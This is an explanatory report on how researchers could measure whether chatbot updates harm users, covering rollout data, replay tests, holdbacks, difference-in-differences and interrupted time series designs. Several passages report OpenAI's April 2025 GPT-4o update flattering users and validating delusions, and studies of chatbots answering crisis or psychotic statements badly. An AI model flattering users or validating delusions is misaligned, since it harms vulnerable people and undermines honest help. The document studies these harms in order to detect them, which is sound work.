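| Both, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Only the later one | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Neither | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

For the 14,260 cars with only a later reading, NHTSA counted 15 crashes before installation but none of the miles. It assumed that the 14,791 cars with neither reading had always had Autosteer, although its own data showed three crashes in those cars before installation. Counting crashes without the corresponding miles inflates the "before" rate. In the table's first two groups combined, which have both readings, the crash rate fell by only 11%.

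Even that 11% depends on the cars with a gap between readings. NHTSA ignored the roughly 59 million miles driven in those gaps, which is 2.6 times the miles it counted before installation in this group. The group's crash rate fell by 77% if all the ignored miles were driven after installation, but rose by about 60% if they were all driven before. The consultancy found that the gaps were concentrated in cars with few recorded miles before Autosteer, so NHTSA had probably undercounted miles before installation more severely than miles after it.

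The 5,714 cars with matching readings do not have this problem. Their crash rate rose 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. Tesla objected in a statement to Autocar that the consultancy had dismissed the data from all the other cars. The objection is partly fair, because those 5,714 cars may not be typical. Nobody knows why their records were complete when others' were not.

The 59% figure has other weaknesses. It is based on 96 crashes, and allowing for chance, the rise could be anywhere from 4% to 143%. The data include only cars that eventually received Autosteer, so any car wrecked beyond repair before then is missing, which would make the earlier period look too safe. But some of the earlier driving took place before features such as automatic emergency braking were active, which would make that period look too dangerous. A comparison with the same models without Autopilot over the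 same years could have helped, but NHTSA had not asked for those data.

Quality Control Systems Corp. also fitted a statistical model that adjusted for mileage, and estimated that the odds of a crash were 2.4 times as high after installation. But in that model, driving more miles was associated with a lower chance of a crash. The consultancy acknowledged that this might mean the data were too inaccurate to judge Autosteer. The odd result also affects the estimate. The cars had twice as many crashes after installation, over somewhat more miles, so a sensible adjustment for mileage should have brought the ratio below 2.

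Both analyses also measured whether Autosteer was installed, not whether drivers used it. Insurance Journal reported in May 2018 that NHTSA called its own work a "cursory comparison" that had not checked whether drivers had Autosteer switched on. The data support neither a 40% fall nor a 59% rise. A chatbot company could make the same error if it counted every crisis among its users but lost some of the records of how much they used the old version.

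### What blurs a chatbot user's record

A chatbot user's exposure can change without any visible event, whereas a car's software has an installation date even if nobody records it. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because, in a passage Willison quotes, it "expected this to be a fairly subtle update". OpenAI then patched the system prompt, which changed the chatbot's behaviour again without changing the model. A researcher who recorded only model names would therefore treat the days before and after the patch as one exposure.

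The model can also change within a conversation. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that the head of ChatGPT confirmed in September 2025 that the system could switch models mid-chat when the topic was sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had picked. Someone who chose GPT-4o and then described a crisis might have received the reply from another model. A researcher who recorded only the user's choice would therefore make the most errors in sensitive or emotional conversations, which are the ones that matter most. To detect these switches, the researcher would need a record of which model produced each message.

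Comparing versions is also difficult when users choose which one to use. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it after protests and retired it in February 2026. Between its return and its retirement, the people using GPT-4o were largely those who had sought it out, and some were deeply attached to it. If they had more crises than GPT-5 users, loneliness might explain both the crises and the choice of model. The date a company changes the default model is more useful to researchers, because users do not choose it.

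Memory also makes exposure harder to determine. When a chatbot draws on past chats, two people using the same version can get different answers to the same question. An update could also keep affecting replies after the company restores the old model, if the chatbot still draws on conversations from when the update was live.

### Dating a change from outside

Outsiders can't see the company's records, but they can send a chatbot the same prompts every day and look for a jump in the answers. They first need to know how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, measured this by sending each prompt twice in a row. Every day from 13 September to 12 October 2026, five chatbot configurations scored 40 actions by US presidents and 15 hypothetical reforms through the interfaces ordinary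 customers use. The two scores a chatbot gave a presidential action on the same day typically differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on a scale from −5 to +5.

The French company Mistral's chatbot changed abruptly on 27 September. Its incognito mode had a new name that day, and a separate "Think" option disappeared the next day.

| Mistral's answers, daily averages | 13–26 September | 27 September–12 October |
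|---|---|---|
| Length of comments on presidential actions (characters) | 30.8 | 89.5 |
| Length of comments on reforms (characters) | 22.6 | 86.5 |
| Size of scores for actions, ignoring the sign | 3.20 | 2.50 |
| Confidence about actions (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 2.92 |
| Scores for reforms (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 3.16 |
| Confidence about reforms (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 2.72 |
| Difference between the day's two runs | 0.66 | 0.46 |
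| Distance from the other chatbots' average | 0.85 | 0.51 |

For each of comment length, confidence and distance from the other chatbots, the daily values after the change were either all higher or all lower than every value before it. There are about 145 million ways to divide 30 days into groups of 14 and 16, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Vasilyev could also date the change independently of the scores, because the interface changed too.

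The 27 September date applies to only one account, however. Mistral moved its customers to the new system in phases starting on 14 September, so other people's answers will have changed on other days. A study that used 27 September for every Mistral user would put some of them in the wrong group.

Vasilyev also found temporary changes. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different training cutoff date on six days in September, and its comments were about 16% longer on those days. The older Opus 5 gave noticeably more neutral judgments on five days in the week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, although its published system prompt had not changed. The cause is unknown. Weekly testing could have missed either episode, as well as GPT-4o's brief April 2025 update.

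A sudden change in a model's answers does not show what caused it. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models from July to November 2024, most of them almost daily. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and tracked how far it was from that model's average answer to the same question. Several models had no internet access, so election news could not explain changes in their answers.

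The answers changed on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October, and each change lasted. The 2 October change affected only GPT-4o and has a clear explanation: the general name "gpt-4o" switched from a version dated May 2024 to one dated August. The date in a version's name may therefore be two months earlier than when people started getting it. The researchers could not explain the two September changes.

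The shift on 3 September is odd because it appeared in several models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Two rival companies are unlikely to have updated their models on the same day, and the researchers had asked for fixed versions of at least two of Anthropic's models. A change in the researchers' own set-up would explain the shift more simply. They did switch to a different version of Perplexity's model at about that time, though this does not prove that they changed anything else. The shifts were also small. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to predict how men and women would vote both before and after 3 September, but afterwards it tended to begin with an apology. A change in wording like this may make no difference to anyone's safety, even if it is statistically clear.

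### Fixed versions

Companies sell developers dated versions of their models, which are supposed to stay the same. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, reported that one of these, the 6 August 2024 version of GPT-4o, had changed between May and June 2026. In the experiment, GPT-4o judged answers from a program that gradually learned which styles of answer won. Liu measured how strongly the habits the program learned on one kind of task affected its learning on another. This measure averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. Liu concluded that only an unannounced update could plausibly explain the difference.

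The sample is small, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. The bigger weakness is that Liu reached GPT-4o through a reseller, so all eight June runs could have shared one technical fault. On 27 June Liu ran two variants of the experiment five times each on the same version through another reseller, and the effect returned, at 1.25 and 1.01. OpenAI could have changed a fixed version and changed it back within weeks, but a fault at the first reseller seems at least as likely. A fault that kept the judge's verdicts from reaching the program would also produce an exact zero in every run, because the program would have learned nothing.

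Outsiders can no longer directly test the April 2025 GPT-4o, the version that most concerns this case, unless OpenAI kept a copy and lets them use it. OpenAI said in March 2025 that it planned to release the improved model then running in ChatGPT as a fixed, dated version, but according to Wu, it never did. The last dated GPT-4o is from 20 November 2024, and in February 2026 OpenAI withdrew "chatgpt-4o-latest", the label through which developers could use the later model.

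### Replay tests

If both versions are available, researchers can run a replay test, in which they give each the same prompts and graders score the answers without knowing which version wrote them. This removes most of the difficulties of observational data because researchers control which prompts each version gets, so differences between users can't explain differences in the answers. Each prompt should go to each version several times because the quality of a model's answers to the same prompt can vary.

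*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested the complaint that GPT-4o's successors had lost its empathy. The study ran 14 scripted ten-turn conversations, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and suicidal thoughts, five times on each of GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. An AI model scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
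| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

On average, the models hardly differed in empathy, but the newer ones were better at recognising a crisis and somewhat more likely to give risky advice. The gaps were larger at particular moments. When a 17-year-old described self-harm early in one of the conversations, GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6, while GPT-5-mini's never went below 7.8.

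These scores need independent confirmation. No human clinicians graded the replies for comparison, and the first author founded the company that makes the scoring tool. The statistical tests treat five runs of one script as five separate conversations, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. The scripted user also can't respond to what the model says, so the test misses the spiral in which a person and a chatbot encourage each other. None of the 14 conversations was about a delusion, so the test has little bearing on the central complaint about the April update.

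*Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (Shen and colleagues, *JAMA Psychiatry*, 2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to psychotic statements. The researchers wrote 79 statements that a person with psychosis might make to ChatGPT, covering delusions, suspicion, grandiosity, hallucinations and disorganised speech. They paired each with a control statement of similar length and structure but without the psychotic content. On 28 and 29 August 2025 they entered all 158 statements into three versions of ChatGPT on its website, producing 474 answers. Two clinicians rated each answer as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate, without knowing which version had produced it. Where their ratings differed by one step, the researchers used the more favourable one.

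| Version | Odds ratio for a worse rating, psychotic against control statements | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Auto (the paid default) | 9.1 | 4.2 to 21.0 |
| GPT-4o (the previous paid default) | 14.2 | 6.1 to 37.2 |
| Free, without an account | 43.4 | 18.4 to 112.8 |

If 10% of control statements had received a less than fully appropriate answer, an odds ratio of 9 would mean that 50% of psychotic statements did, which is five times the rate, not nine. An odds ratio of 43 would mean 83%. All three versions did badly by this standard. In a combined analysis, GPT-5 Auto's odds ratio was clearly lower than the free version's, at about a third of it. The intervals for GPT-5 Auto and GPT-4o overlap too much to tell from this test whether replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 Auto made ChatGPT safer for people with psychosis.

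The researchers used the website, so they tested something close to what customers got. But their "GPT-4o" was whatever ChatGPT supplied under that name in late August, four months after OpenAI had withdrawn the sycophantic update. Psychiatric News Alert reports that OpenAI had issued at least two newer versions by the time the paper came out in March 2026. Testing single statements may also understate the danger, since Bergson and colleagues cite simulations in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations.

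Replay tests can show that two versions behave differently and suggest which harms to look for. For example, a large drop in crisis recognition with teenagers would be a reason to examine self-harm among teenage users. The tests cannot show that anyone was harmed, because that depends on how many people send similar messages, how often their version answers badly, and whether they act on the answer. To find out how many people were harmed, researchers have to count harms among real users, preferably users who received different versions for reasons unrelated to their health.

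## Staged rollouts, holdbacks and eligibility cutoffs

Ideally, chance decides which users have which version. A company can arrange this through a staged rollout, releasing an update to some users before others, if it picks the first users at random. It can also keep a holdback, a randomly chosen group that stays on the old version for comparison after everyone else has updated. Software companies routinely use such groups to test whether a change increases use of a product, and they could use the same groups to measure harm.

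### What random assignment takes care of

Suppose a company updates its chatbot in May and holds back a random 1% of users. Newspapers then cover the update and millions of people join. Comparing June with April would mix the update's effects with those of the publicity and the newcomers. Comparing updated users with holdback users in June removes both of these other effects, because the two groups are exposed to the same publicity and come from the same user base, provided the company also assigns newcomers at random.

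If the update raises harm from 10 to 12 cases per million users a month, and publicity raises the share of cases that people report from 10% to 40%, monthly reports per million users rise from 1 to 4.8 in the updated group and from 1 to 4 in the holdback. Dividing 4.8 by 4 gives 1.2, the true ratio of harm with the update to harm without it, so the analyst doesn't need to know the reporting probability.

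Comparing harm reports from updated and holdback users works only if both groups report equally readily, and users who know their version may not. In April 2025 the flattery was hard to miss, so users could have recognized the new version even if the company had hidden its name. Someone who had read that this version was dangerous might blame it for a bad week, while a holdback user with the same bad week would have no reason to complain. If the true ratio of harms is 12 to 10, but updated users report 40% of harms and holdback users 20%, the reported ratio becomes 4.8 to 2, and a 20% increase in harm looks like a 140% increase. Outcomes such as hospital admissions are safer to count because they are recorded whether or not anyone suspects the chatbot.

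Random assignment balances the groups only at the time users are assigned. An update might lead struggling users to stay when they would otherwise have quit. The updated group would then have more struggling people among its active users, and more harm per active user, even if the chatbot had caused none of that harm. Counting harm among everyone originally assigned, including people who have left, corrects for this. Chat logs aren't enough for that count because people who leave stop appearing in them.

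### OpenAI's test before the April 2025 release

OpenAI ran an A/B test before it released the April update. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions to different users, normally at random, and compares the results. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many candidate versions of GPT-4o and tried a handful on users. The standout, called HH inside the company, became the April update.

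In such tests, OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Good results on these measures were not evidence of safety, because people tend to like a model that flatters them, and a sycophantic model would likely get high approval whether or not it harmed them. The ratings were an especially weak check because OpenAI had also used such ratings in training, so the tests partly measured how well that training had worked. More frequent use is also ambiguous, since people return both to a useful tool and to one they have become dependent on.

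Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company released it because of positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision and committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence even when A/B results look good. It also planned an opt-in "alpha" phase for users to test some updates early. Volunteers may notice a problem sooner, but they are not a random sample, so their rate of harm would not reliably indicate the rate among other users.

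The A/B test may still contain the best available evidence about the April update. Its participants used HH before any publicity, and presumably without knowing which version they had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI has since begun searching conversations for discussions of suicide and self-harm. If the company kept the test conversations and a record of who had which version, it could run the same search on both groups. How much it could learn would depend on the test's size and length, but OpenAI has said only that the test involved a small number of users.

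The release itself is much less useful. The last users got the update only about a day after the first, and after that nobody remained on the old version. With hundreds of millions of users, one day is long enough to detect a change in how people talk to a chatbot, but not to observe a delusion that takes weeks to develop. OpenAI also didn't explain how it decided who got the update first. The rollback created another day of mixed versions, but the users on the restored version had just spent several days with the sycophantic one.

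### How many users a test needs

A comparison can miss a real effect because it includes too few people. Researchers usually plan for 80% power at the 5% level. This means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a chosen size if it exists, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect at all. The number of users needed in each group is then approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

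where p₁ is the share of people with the outcome on the old version and p₂ the share on the new one. The 7.85 comes from the choice of 80% and 5%.

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, as reported in the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. From this baseline, a 10% relative rise would bring the rate to 0.165%. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.003145 ÷ 0.0000000225, or about 1.1 million users in each group.

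Deaths are far rarer. The CDC's *Suicide and Self-Harm Injury* reports 14.4 suicides per 100,000 people in the United States in 2024, or about 0.28 per 100,000 a week. If chatbot users died by suicide at the same rate, detecting a 10% rise within one week would take about 600 million users in each group, more than ChatGPT had in April 2025.

| Outcome on the old version | Users per group to detect a 10% rise | A 50% rise | A doubling |
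|---|---|---|---|
| A condition affecting 25% of people | 4,900 | 210 | 55 |
| Signs of suicidal planning in a week (0.15%) | 1.1 million | 52,000 | 16,000 |
| Suicide deaths over a year | 11 million | 550,000 | 160,000 |
| Suicide deaths over a week | 600 million | 28 million | 8.5 million |

A short test therefore can't use deaths as its main outcome unless the effect is enormous. It needs a more common outcome, such as signs of distress in conversations or answers to a questionnaire. But a warmer model might lead people to mention suicidal thoughts they already had, which would raise the number of mentions in conversations without any rise in suicidal thinking. Researchers would have to check that number against surveys or medical records.

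A longer holdback needs fewer people to detect an effect on events such as deaths, because the events accumulate. If the effect lasts all year, a year of follow-up needs about a fiftieth as many people as a week. The reduction is smaller for signs of distress in conversations, because many of the same people may show them week after week. A longer holdback can also catch harms that take months to develop, which a one-week holdback would miss even if it were perfectly randomised.

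The holdback can be small when almost everyone else has the update, because the updated group then adds hardly any chance variation to the comparison. Detecting the 10% rise in suicidal conversations takes a holdback of about 520,000 people, roughly 0.1% of ChatGPT's users in April 2025.

Averages across all users may also hide harm to a small group. OpenAI found that emotional use of ChatGPT was concentrated in a small group of users and warned that its impact may not be noticeable in platform-wide averages. Suppose 1% of users account for a tenth of all suicidal conversations, and an update doubles the rate among them without affecting anyone else. The overall rate rises by 10%, which takes 1.1 million users per group to detect. A test confined to the high-risk users would need only about 1,500 per group, because their rate doubles from a baseline of 1.5%. Researchers must identify these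 users from their behavior before the update, since the update may change who uses the chatbot heavily.

### Releases that follow subscription, region or device

Companies often release an update first to paying subscribers, to one country or to one kind of phone, so the people who get it early already differ from those who get it later. Subscribers probably use a chatbot more and rely on it for different things. Countries have different health services and newspapers, so publicity may not reach both groups equally.

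Difference-in-differences allows for groups that start at different levels. It compares changes:

effect = (updated group after − updated group before) − (other group after − other group before)

In this invented example, subscribers get an update in May and free users get it later.

| Reports of harm per million users | April | May | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers, updated in May | 20 | 30 | +10 |
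| Free users, not yet updated | 10 | 15 | +5 |

The estimate is 10 − 5, or 5 extra reports per million. It is correct only if the parallel trends assumption holds, meaning that the subscribers' figure would also have risen by 5 without the update.

This is doubtful here because both groups' reports rose by half. Publicity that made everyone 50% more likely to report would produce these figures even if the update had no effect, because it would add more reports in the group that had more to begin with. Comparing percentage changes would solve this problem, but it would mislead if the outside influence added the same number of harms to each group. The analyst has to decide which kind of influence is more plausible before looking at the results.

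*Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (Callaway and Sant'Anna, 2018) calls parallel trends "fundamentally untestable", but earlier months offer a partial check. If subscribers' reports were already rising faster in February and March, the comparison is unreliable. Even if they weren't, something other than the update could still have affected subscribers in May.

### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

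The best-known study to apply this design to a technology's effect on mental health is about Facebook. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other colleges over the next two and a half years. Students needed a college email address to join, so the date their college got access determined when they could start. For *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) collected the dates for 775 colleges, partly from archived copies of Facebook's front page. They combined these with more than 430,000 responses to a national student health survey that ran twice a year from 2000 to 2008.

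The researchers compared changes in mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with changes over the same period at colleges whose access had not changed. To protect the colleges' identities, the survey's owner told the researchers only the semester each college got access, which sorted the colleges into four groups. The outcome was an index of all the survey's questions about recent mental health, from feeling hopeless to taking antidepressants.

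Facebook's arrival worsened the index by 0.085 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.15. The researchers translated this into a rise of 2 percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25%. The effect is about 22% as large as that of losing a job. They also calculated that Facebook could account for about 24% of the increase in severe depression among students between 2000 and 2019. That figure deserves much less weight because it assumes that Facebook's effect stayed the same for years and did not accumulate, but the study found that the effect grew with exposure.

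Whole colleges received Facebook at once, so the estimate includes any effect on the roughly 15% of students without accounts. A test that randomly assigned individual students could have missed this effect, because the comparison group would still have lived among students with Facebook and could have been affected too, which is known as spillover. The researchers also considered whether students had merely become more willing to admit to problems, the survey equivalent of stimulated reporting, and rejected that explanation.

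The chief weakness is the order of the release. Facebook went first to elite universities and last to a range of less selective institutions, including community colleges. Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, points out that students in the first group already had worse mental health before Facebook existed, by about as much as the estimated effect. It takes some faith to subtract a gap that large and assume that Harvard and a community college would otherwise have changed in parallel. (Eckles has worked for Facebook and Twitter, and disclosed this.)

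Dropping either the first or the last group also makes the result statistically insignificant. Without the first group, the estimate falls from 0.085 to 0.059, with an interval of roughly −0.02 to 0.14, which Eckles acknowledges is still compatible with the original estimate. Braghieri and colleagues replied that one would expect a smaller estimate without the first group, because its students were at higher risk and had Facebook for the longest time.

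A second analysis in the study avoids the problem by comparing students at the same college, in the same survey, whose length of access to Facebook differed because they started college in different years. Students with longer access again had worse mental health. Together the two analyses make a real effect of early Facebook fairly likely, but its size remains uncertain. Facebook opened to colleges gradually, partly because its server capacity was limited, and choosing their order at random would have made the answer much clearer.

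### When an update reaches several groups in turn

A release in several stages can mislead the usual statistical method even when parallel trends holds. That method, two-way fixed effects regression, fits the equation

outcome = group level + period level + β × (1 if the group has the update, otherwise 0) + error

and takes β as the effect. In the example below, nothing changes except through the update, which adds 2 harms per million in a group's first week and 8 in its second.

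| Harms per million users | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group, updated from week 2 | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Second group, updated from week 3 | 10 | 10 | 12 |

The three effects are 2, 8 and 2, which average 4. The regression estimate is −1, so a harmful update appears to protect people.

This happens because the regression's answer is a weighted average of all the simple comparisons between pairs of groups, as the economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon explained. Here there are two comparisons, with equal weight. From week 1 to week 2, the first group rises by 2 and the second by 0, which correctly gives 2. From week 2 to week 3, the second group rises by 2 and the first by 6, which gives −4. The second comparison uses an already treated group as the control. The software guide *Introduction to DiD with Multiple Time* labels such comparisons "bad!!!". They treat the first group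 as if the update no longer affected it, although its harms are still climbing because of the update.

Randomizing the order of the rollout does not fix this. Athey and Imbens (2018), in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption*, prove that with random dates the usual method gives an unbiased estimate of a particular weighted average of effects. But the weights can still be unhelpful, and the method would still produce −1 in the example if the order had been random. With random dates, the analyst can instead compare updated users with those still waiting, week by week.

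Callaway and Sant'Anna solve this by estimating a separate effect for each group in each period, comparing each group only with people who have not yet been treated, and then averaging the effects. In the example, this gives the correct answer of 2 for the first group in week 2, but no estimate for week 3, when everyone has the update. A holdback that stayed at 10 throughout would supply the missing comparison, and the average would be 4. Adding an equally large holdback would also improve the ordinary regression's estimate, but only to 2.

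Their method assumes that a group keeps the treatment once it receives it. OpenAI's rollback breaks that assumption, so an analyst would have to stop the comparison on 28 April or treat the period after the rollback as a separate condition, since the update's effects may have persisted.

Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to re-run 1,430 analyses from 116 economics papers. Switching from the usual regression to a newer method reversed the sign of the estimate in 12% to 15% of comparisons, depending on the method. Many of those estimates were close to zero, and Hull puts the chance of a statistically significant estimate with the wrong sign at 0.7% to 2.4%. The newer methods were also less precise.

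Findings from studies of companies and platforms, which are closer to the chatbot case, hold up less well. Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, applied Hull's procedure to 355 analyses from 40 papers and found reversals in 18% to 25% of comparisons. The disagreements clustered in a few papers, in data where units entered and left, and in designs where every unit eventually got the treatment. In a chatbot release without a holdback, users also come and go, and all of them eventually get the update.

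The Facebook study shows the problem on a small scale. The estimated effect stayed roughly flat after Facebook's arrival under ordinary regression, but grew under four newer methods. Braghieri and colleagues attribute the flat estimate to the ordinary method's comparison group, which included colleges that already had Facebook.

Even the newer methods need an accurate date for when each user got the update. *Staggered Adoption DiD Designs with Misclassification and Anticipation* (2025) shows that they give biased estimates when the data put people in the wrong group or when people react before the treatment starts.

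### Cutoffs that decide who gets which version

Sometimes an eligibility cutoff is nearly as good as random assignment for estimating a version's effect. If everyone on one side of the cutoff gets the version and everyone on the other side does not, people just above and just below it should be very similar, so a sudden jump in harm at the cutoff is probably due to the version. This design, called regression discontinuity, requires that people can't choose their side and that nothing else relevant changes at the same point.

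Replika, an AI companion app, created such a cutoff in 2023. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes how Italy's data protection authority ordered the app on 3 February to stop processing Italians' data. The company responded by removing erotic roleplay for users everywhere, and many were distraught. On 24 March it offered the old version back to people who had signed up before 1 February.

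De Freitas and colleagues studied the removal by comparing users' posts before and after it. The later cutoff would also allow a study of the effect of restoring the old version. A user who joined on 30 January could restore it, but one who joined on 2 February could not, and neither could have known in advance that the date would matter. A researcher with sign-up dates could compare the two groups from 24 March onwards.

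Restoring the old version was optional, so the jump at the cutoff would measure the effect of having the choice. Suppose the rate of distress is 2 percentage points lower among users who joined just before the cutoff than among those who joined just after it, and 40% of eligible users restored the old version. Dividing 2 by 0.4 gives a reduction of 5 points among those who restored it, assuming the offer had no effect on the rest. The sample would be small, because only people who joined around the end of January are close enough to the cutoff. They had also known their companions for just a few days before the change, so the result could be quite different for someone who had been attached to one for two years.

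In November 2025, Character.AI, an app whose users talk with invented characters, stopped people under 18 from having open-ended chats. Researchers could use this age cutoff to compare self-harm rates among people just under and just over 18. This design is weaker than the Replika one because a 17-year-old can claim to be 18, and those most attached to the app have the strongest motive to do so. An unusual number of accounts with ages just above 18 could mean that users had lied about their age. Birth dates from medical records would avoid this problem, but those records do not show who used the app. If one in ten 17-year-olds used it, the effect in the whole age group would be a tenth as large, and detecting it would take about 100 times as many people.

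Many people also leave school, leave home or move from child to adult health services at 18. Other chatbots may switch to their adult settings at that age too, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI planned a more restrictive model for teenagers. Researchers can account for differences that existed before Character.AI's rule by comparing the jump in self-harm at 18 before and after the rule began. If self-harm was 2 per 10,000 higher just above 18 in earlier years and 5 per 10,000 higher afterwards, the extra 3 per 10,000 is the better estimate of what the rule prevented among younger users. New rules at other companies would still distort this estimate if they began at about the same time. The comparison concerns access to a chatbot, so it can't establish whether one version was more dangerous than another.

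### The records and the ethics

For a randomised comparison, researchers need a record of each person's assigned group, the version each person actually received and when, and outcomes for everyone assigned. They also need pre-update data, such as each person's chatbot use, to check that the groups were alike and to identify people at high risk. For a comparison around an eligibility cutoff, they need each person's exact sign-up date or birth date. Companies hold most of this data, but not the medical outcomes. A company that didn't assign users at random during the rollout can't do so afterwards.

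Testing an update that might hurt people is open to objection, but it exposes far fewer people than releasing the update to everyone untested. *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, by the blogger varunprajan, describes companies such as OpenAI as "essentially running psychology experiments on millions of people" without outside supervision. But if an update raises the share of users with suicidal conversations from 0.15% to 0.165%, a test on 1.1 million people adds about 165 such users a week, while a release to 500 million adds 75,000. Without a comparison group, that increase may go unnoticed.

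Deciding whether to stop a rollout is harder when early results look bad but are not yet conclusive. Medical trials often leave this decision to an independent committee, which sees the interim results and follows rules set in advance. The rules matter because frequent checks produce false alarms. Five evenly spaced checks at the usual 5% significance level raise the chance of at least one false alarm from 5% to about 14%. A company may reasonably accept that risk and stop on weaker evidence than it would need to publish a finding, since delaying a chatbot update unnecessarily usually does users little harm.

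A holdback can put users at risk when the older model is the more harmful one. GPT-5 was less likely than GPT-4o to validate delusions, so a year-long holdback from that update would have kept some people on the riskier model for the sake of the comparison. The company could exclude users who had already shown signs of crisis, though it would then learn less about them. It could also move the rest of the holdback to the new model once the difference was clear.

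Once a company decides to withdraw an update, it should not slow the withdrawal to collect data. OpenAI needed around 24 hours to restore the old GPT-4o. It could have moved users who had shown signs of crisis first and the others in random order, which would have allowed a short comparison of the two versions without keeping the update live any longer.

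## Interrupted time series: comparing what followed an update with the earlier trend

When almost everyone gets an update at once, as ChatGPT's users did in April 2025, nobody stays on the old version long enough to serve as a comparison. Researchers can instead compare users with their own past. An interrupted time series extends the trend from before the update and treats this projection as the counterfactual. The estimated effect is the gap between the projection and what followed.

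Outsiders can use this design because it needs only the date of the update and dated counts of an outcome, such as hospital visits. Slow changes in the population, such as ageing, cause little bias because the earlier trend already reflects them. But the estimate also includes the effects of anything else that changed abruptly at the same time.

### The segmented regression model

The simplest version fits one straight line before the update and another after it:

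Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃(T − T₀)X + error

Y is the outcome at time T, and T₀ is the time of the update. X is 0 before the update and 1 from then on. β₀ is the level at the start of the data, β₁ is the slope of the earlier trend, β₂ is the jump at the update, and β₃ is the change in slope afterwards.

Suppose the number of crises among a chatbot's users starts at 100 a day and grows by 0.5 each day. On day 60, an update immediately adds 12 crises a day, and the daily number then grows by an extra 0.3 each day. By day 70, the old trend would have reached 135. With the update, the total is 135 + 12 + (0.3 × 10) = 150, so the update accounts for 15 of that day's crises.

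The coefficients are easy to misread. A widely used tutorial, *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016), originally multiplied β₃ by T instead of T − T₀. With that equation, β₂ in the example is 12 − (0.3 × 60) = −6, and anyone who mistook β₂ for the jump would conclude that a harmful update had prevented crises. A *Corrigendum* (2020) fixed the equation.

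An update's effect can also take a different shape, such as a temporary or delayed rise. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise choosing the shape before looking at the outcome data, because trying several and keeping the best fit makes it easier to mistake chance for an effect.

### Seasons, runs of bad days and coincidences

Many outcomes vary with the time of year. Schaffer, Dobbins and Pearson (2021), in *Interrupted time series analysis using autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) models*, describe an Australian rule that, from 1 January 2014, stopped doctors from allowing refills on new prescriptions for low-dose quetiapine, an antipsychotic. Australians collect extra medicine in December, when many qualify for lower prices, so sales drop every January. An analysis that ignored this pattern would count the usual January drop as an effect of the rule. After adjusting for it, the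 researchers estimated that the number of prescriptions filled per month fell by 3,285 immediately and by a further 1,397 each month after that.

Neighbouring days also tend to resemble each other, which is called autocorrelation. A heatwave might raise hospital visits for a week, and a model that treats those seven days as independent will count one event seven times. If half of each day's deviation from the trend carries over to the next, 90 days of data estimate the average about as precisely as 30 independent days would. A margin of error that ignores this is too narrow by a factor of about 1.7. Schaffer and colleagues cite a 2015 review in which a third of studies did not report checking for autocorrelation and two thirds did not report adjusting for seasons.

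These corrections often affect the certainty of a result more than its size. Using a simple model, Lopez Bernal and colleagues estimated that hospital admissions for acute heart disease fell by 11% (95% confidence interval 7% to 14%) after Italy banned smoking in public places in January 2005. When they allowed for seasons and for counts that varied more than chance would predict, the estimate hardly changed, but the interval widened to 5% to 16%.

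These adjustments don't help if something else happened at about the same time. For example, the release of o3 and o4-mini about a week before the GPT-4o update could account for a rise in a monthly or even a weekly series. A hospital might also change how it records self-harm, or people might react before the event. Schaffer and colleagues note that doctors in Australia began prescribing less of the tranquilliser alprazolam once they heard that restrictions were coming.

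### Forecasting instead of drawing a line

A straight line fits many series poorly. In the forecasting version of the design, researchers train a model only on data from before the event, use it to predict the following months, and subtract the predictions from the observed values.

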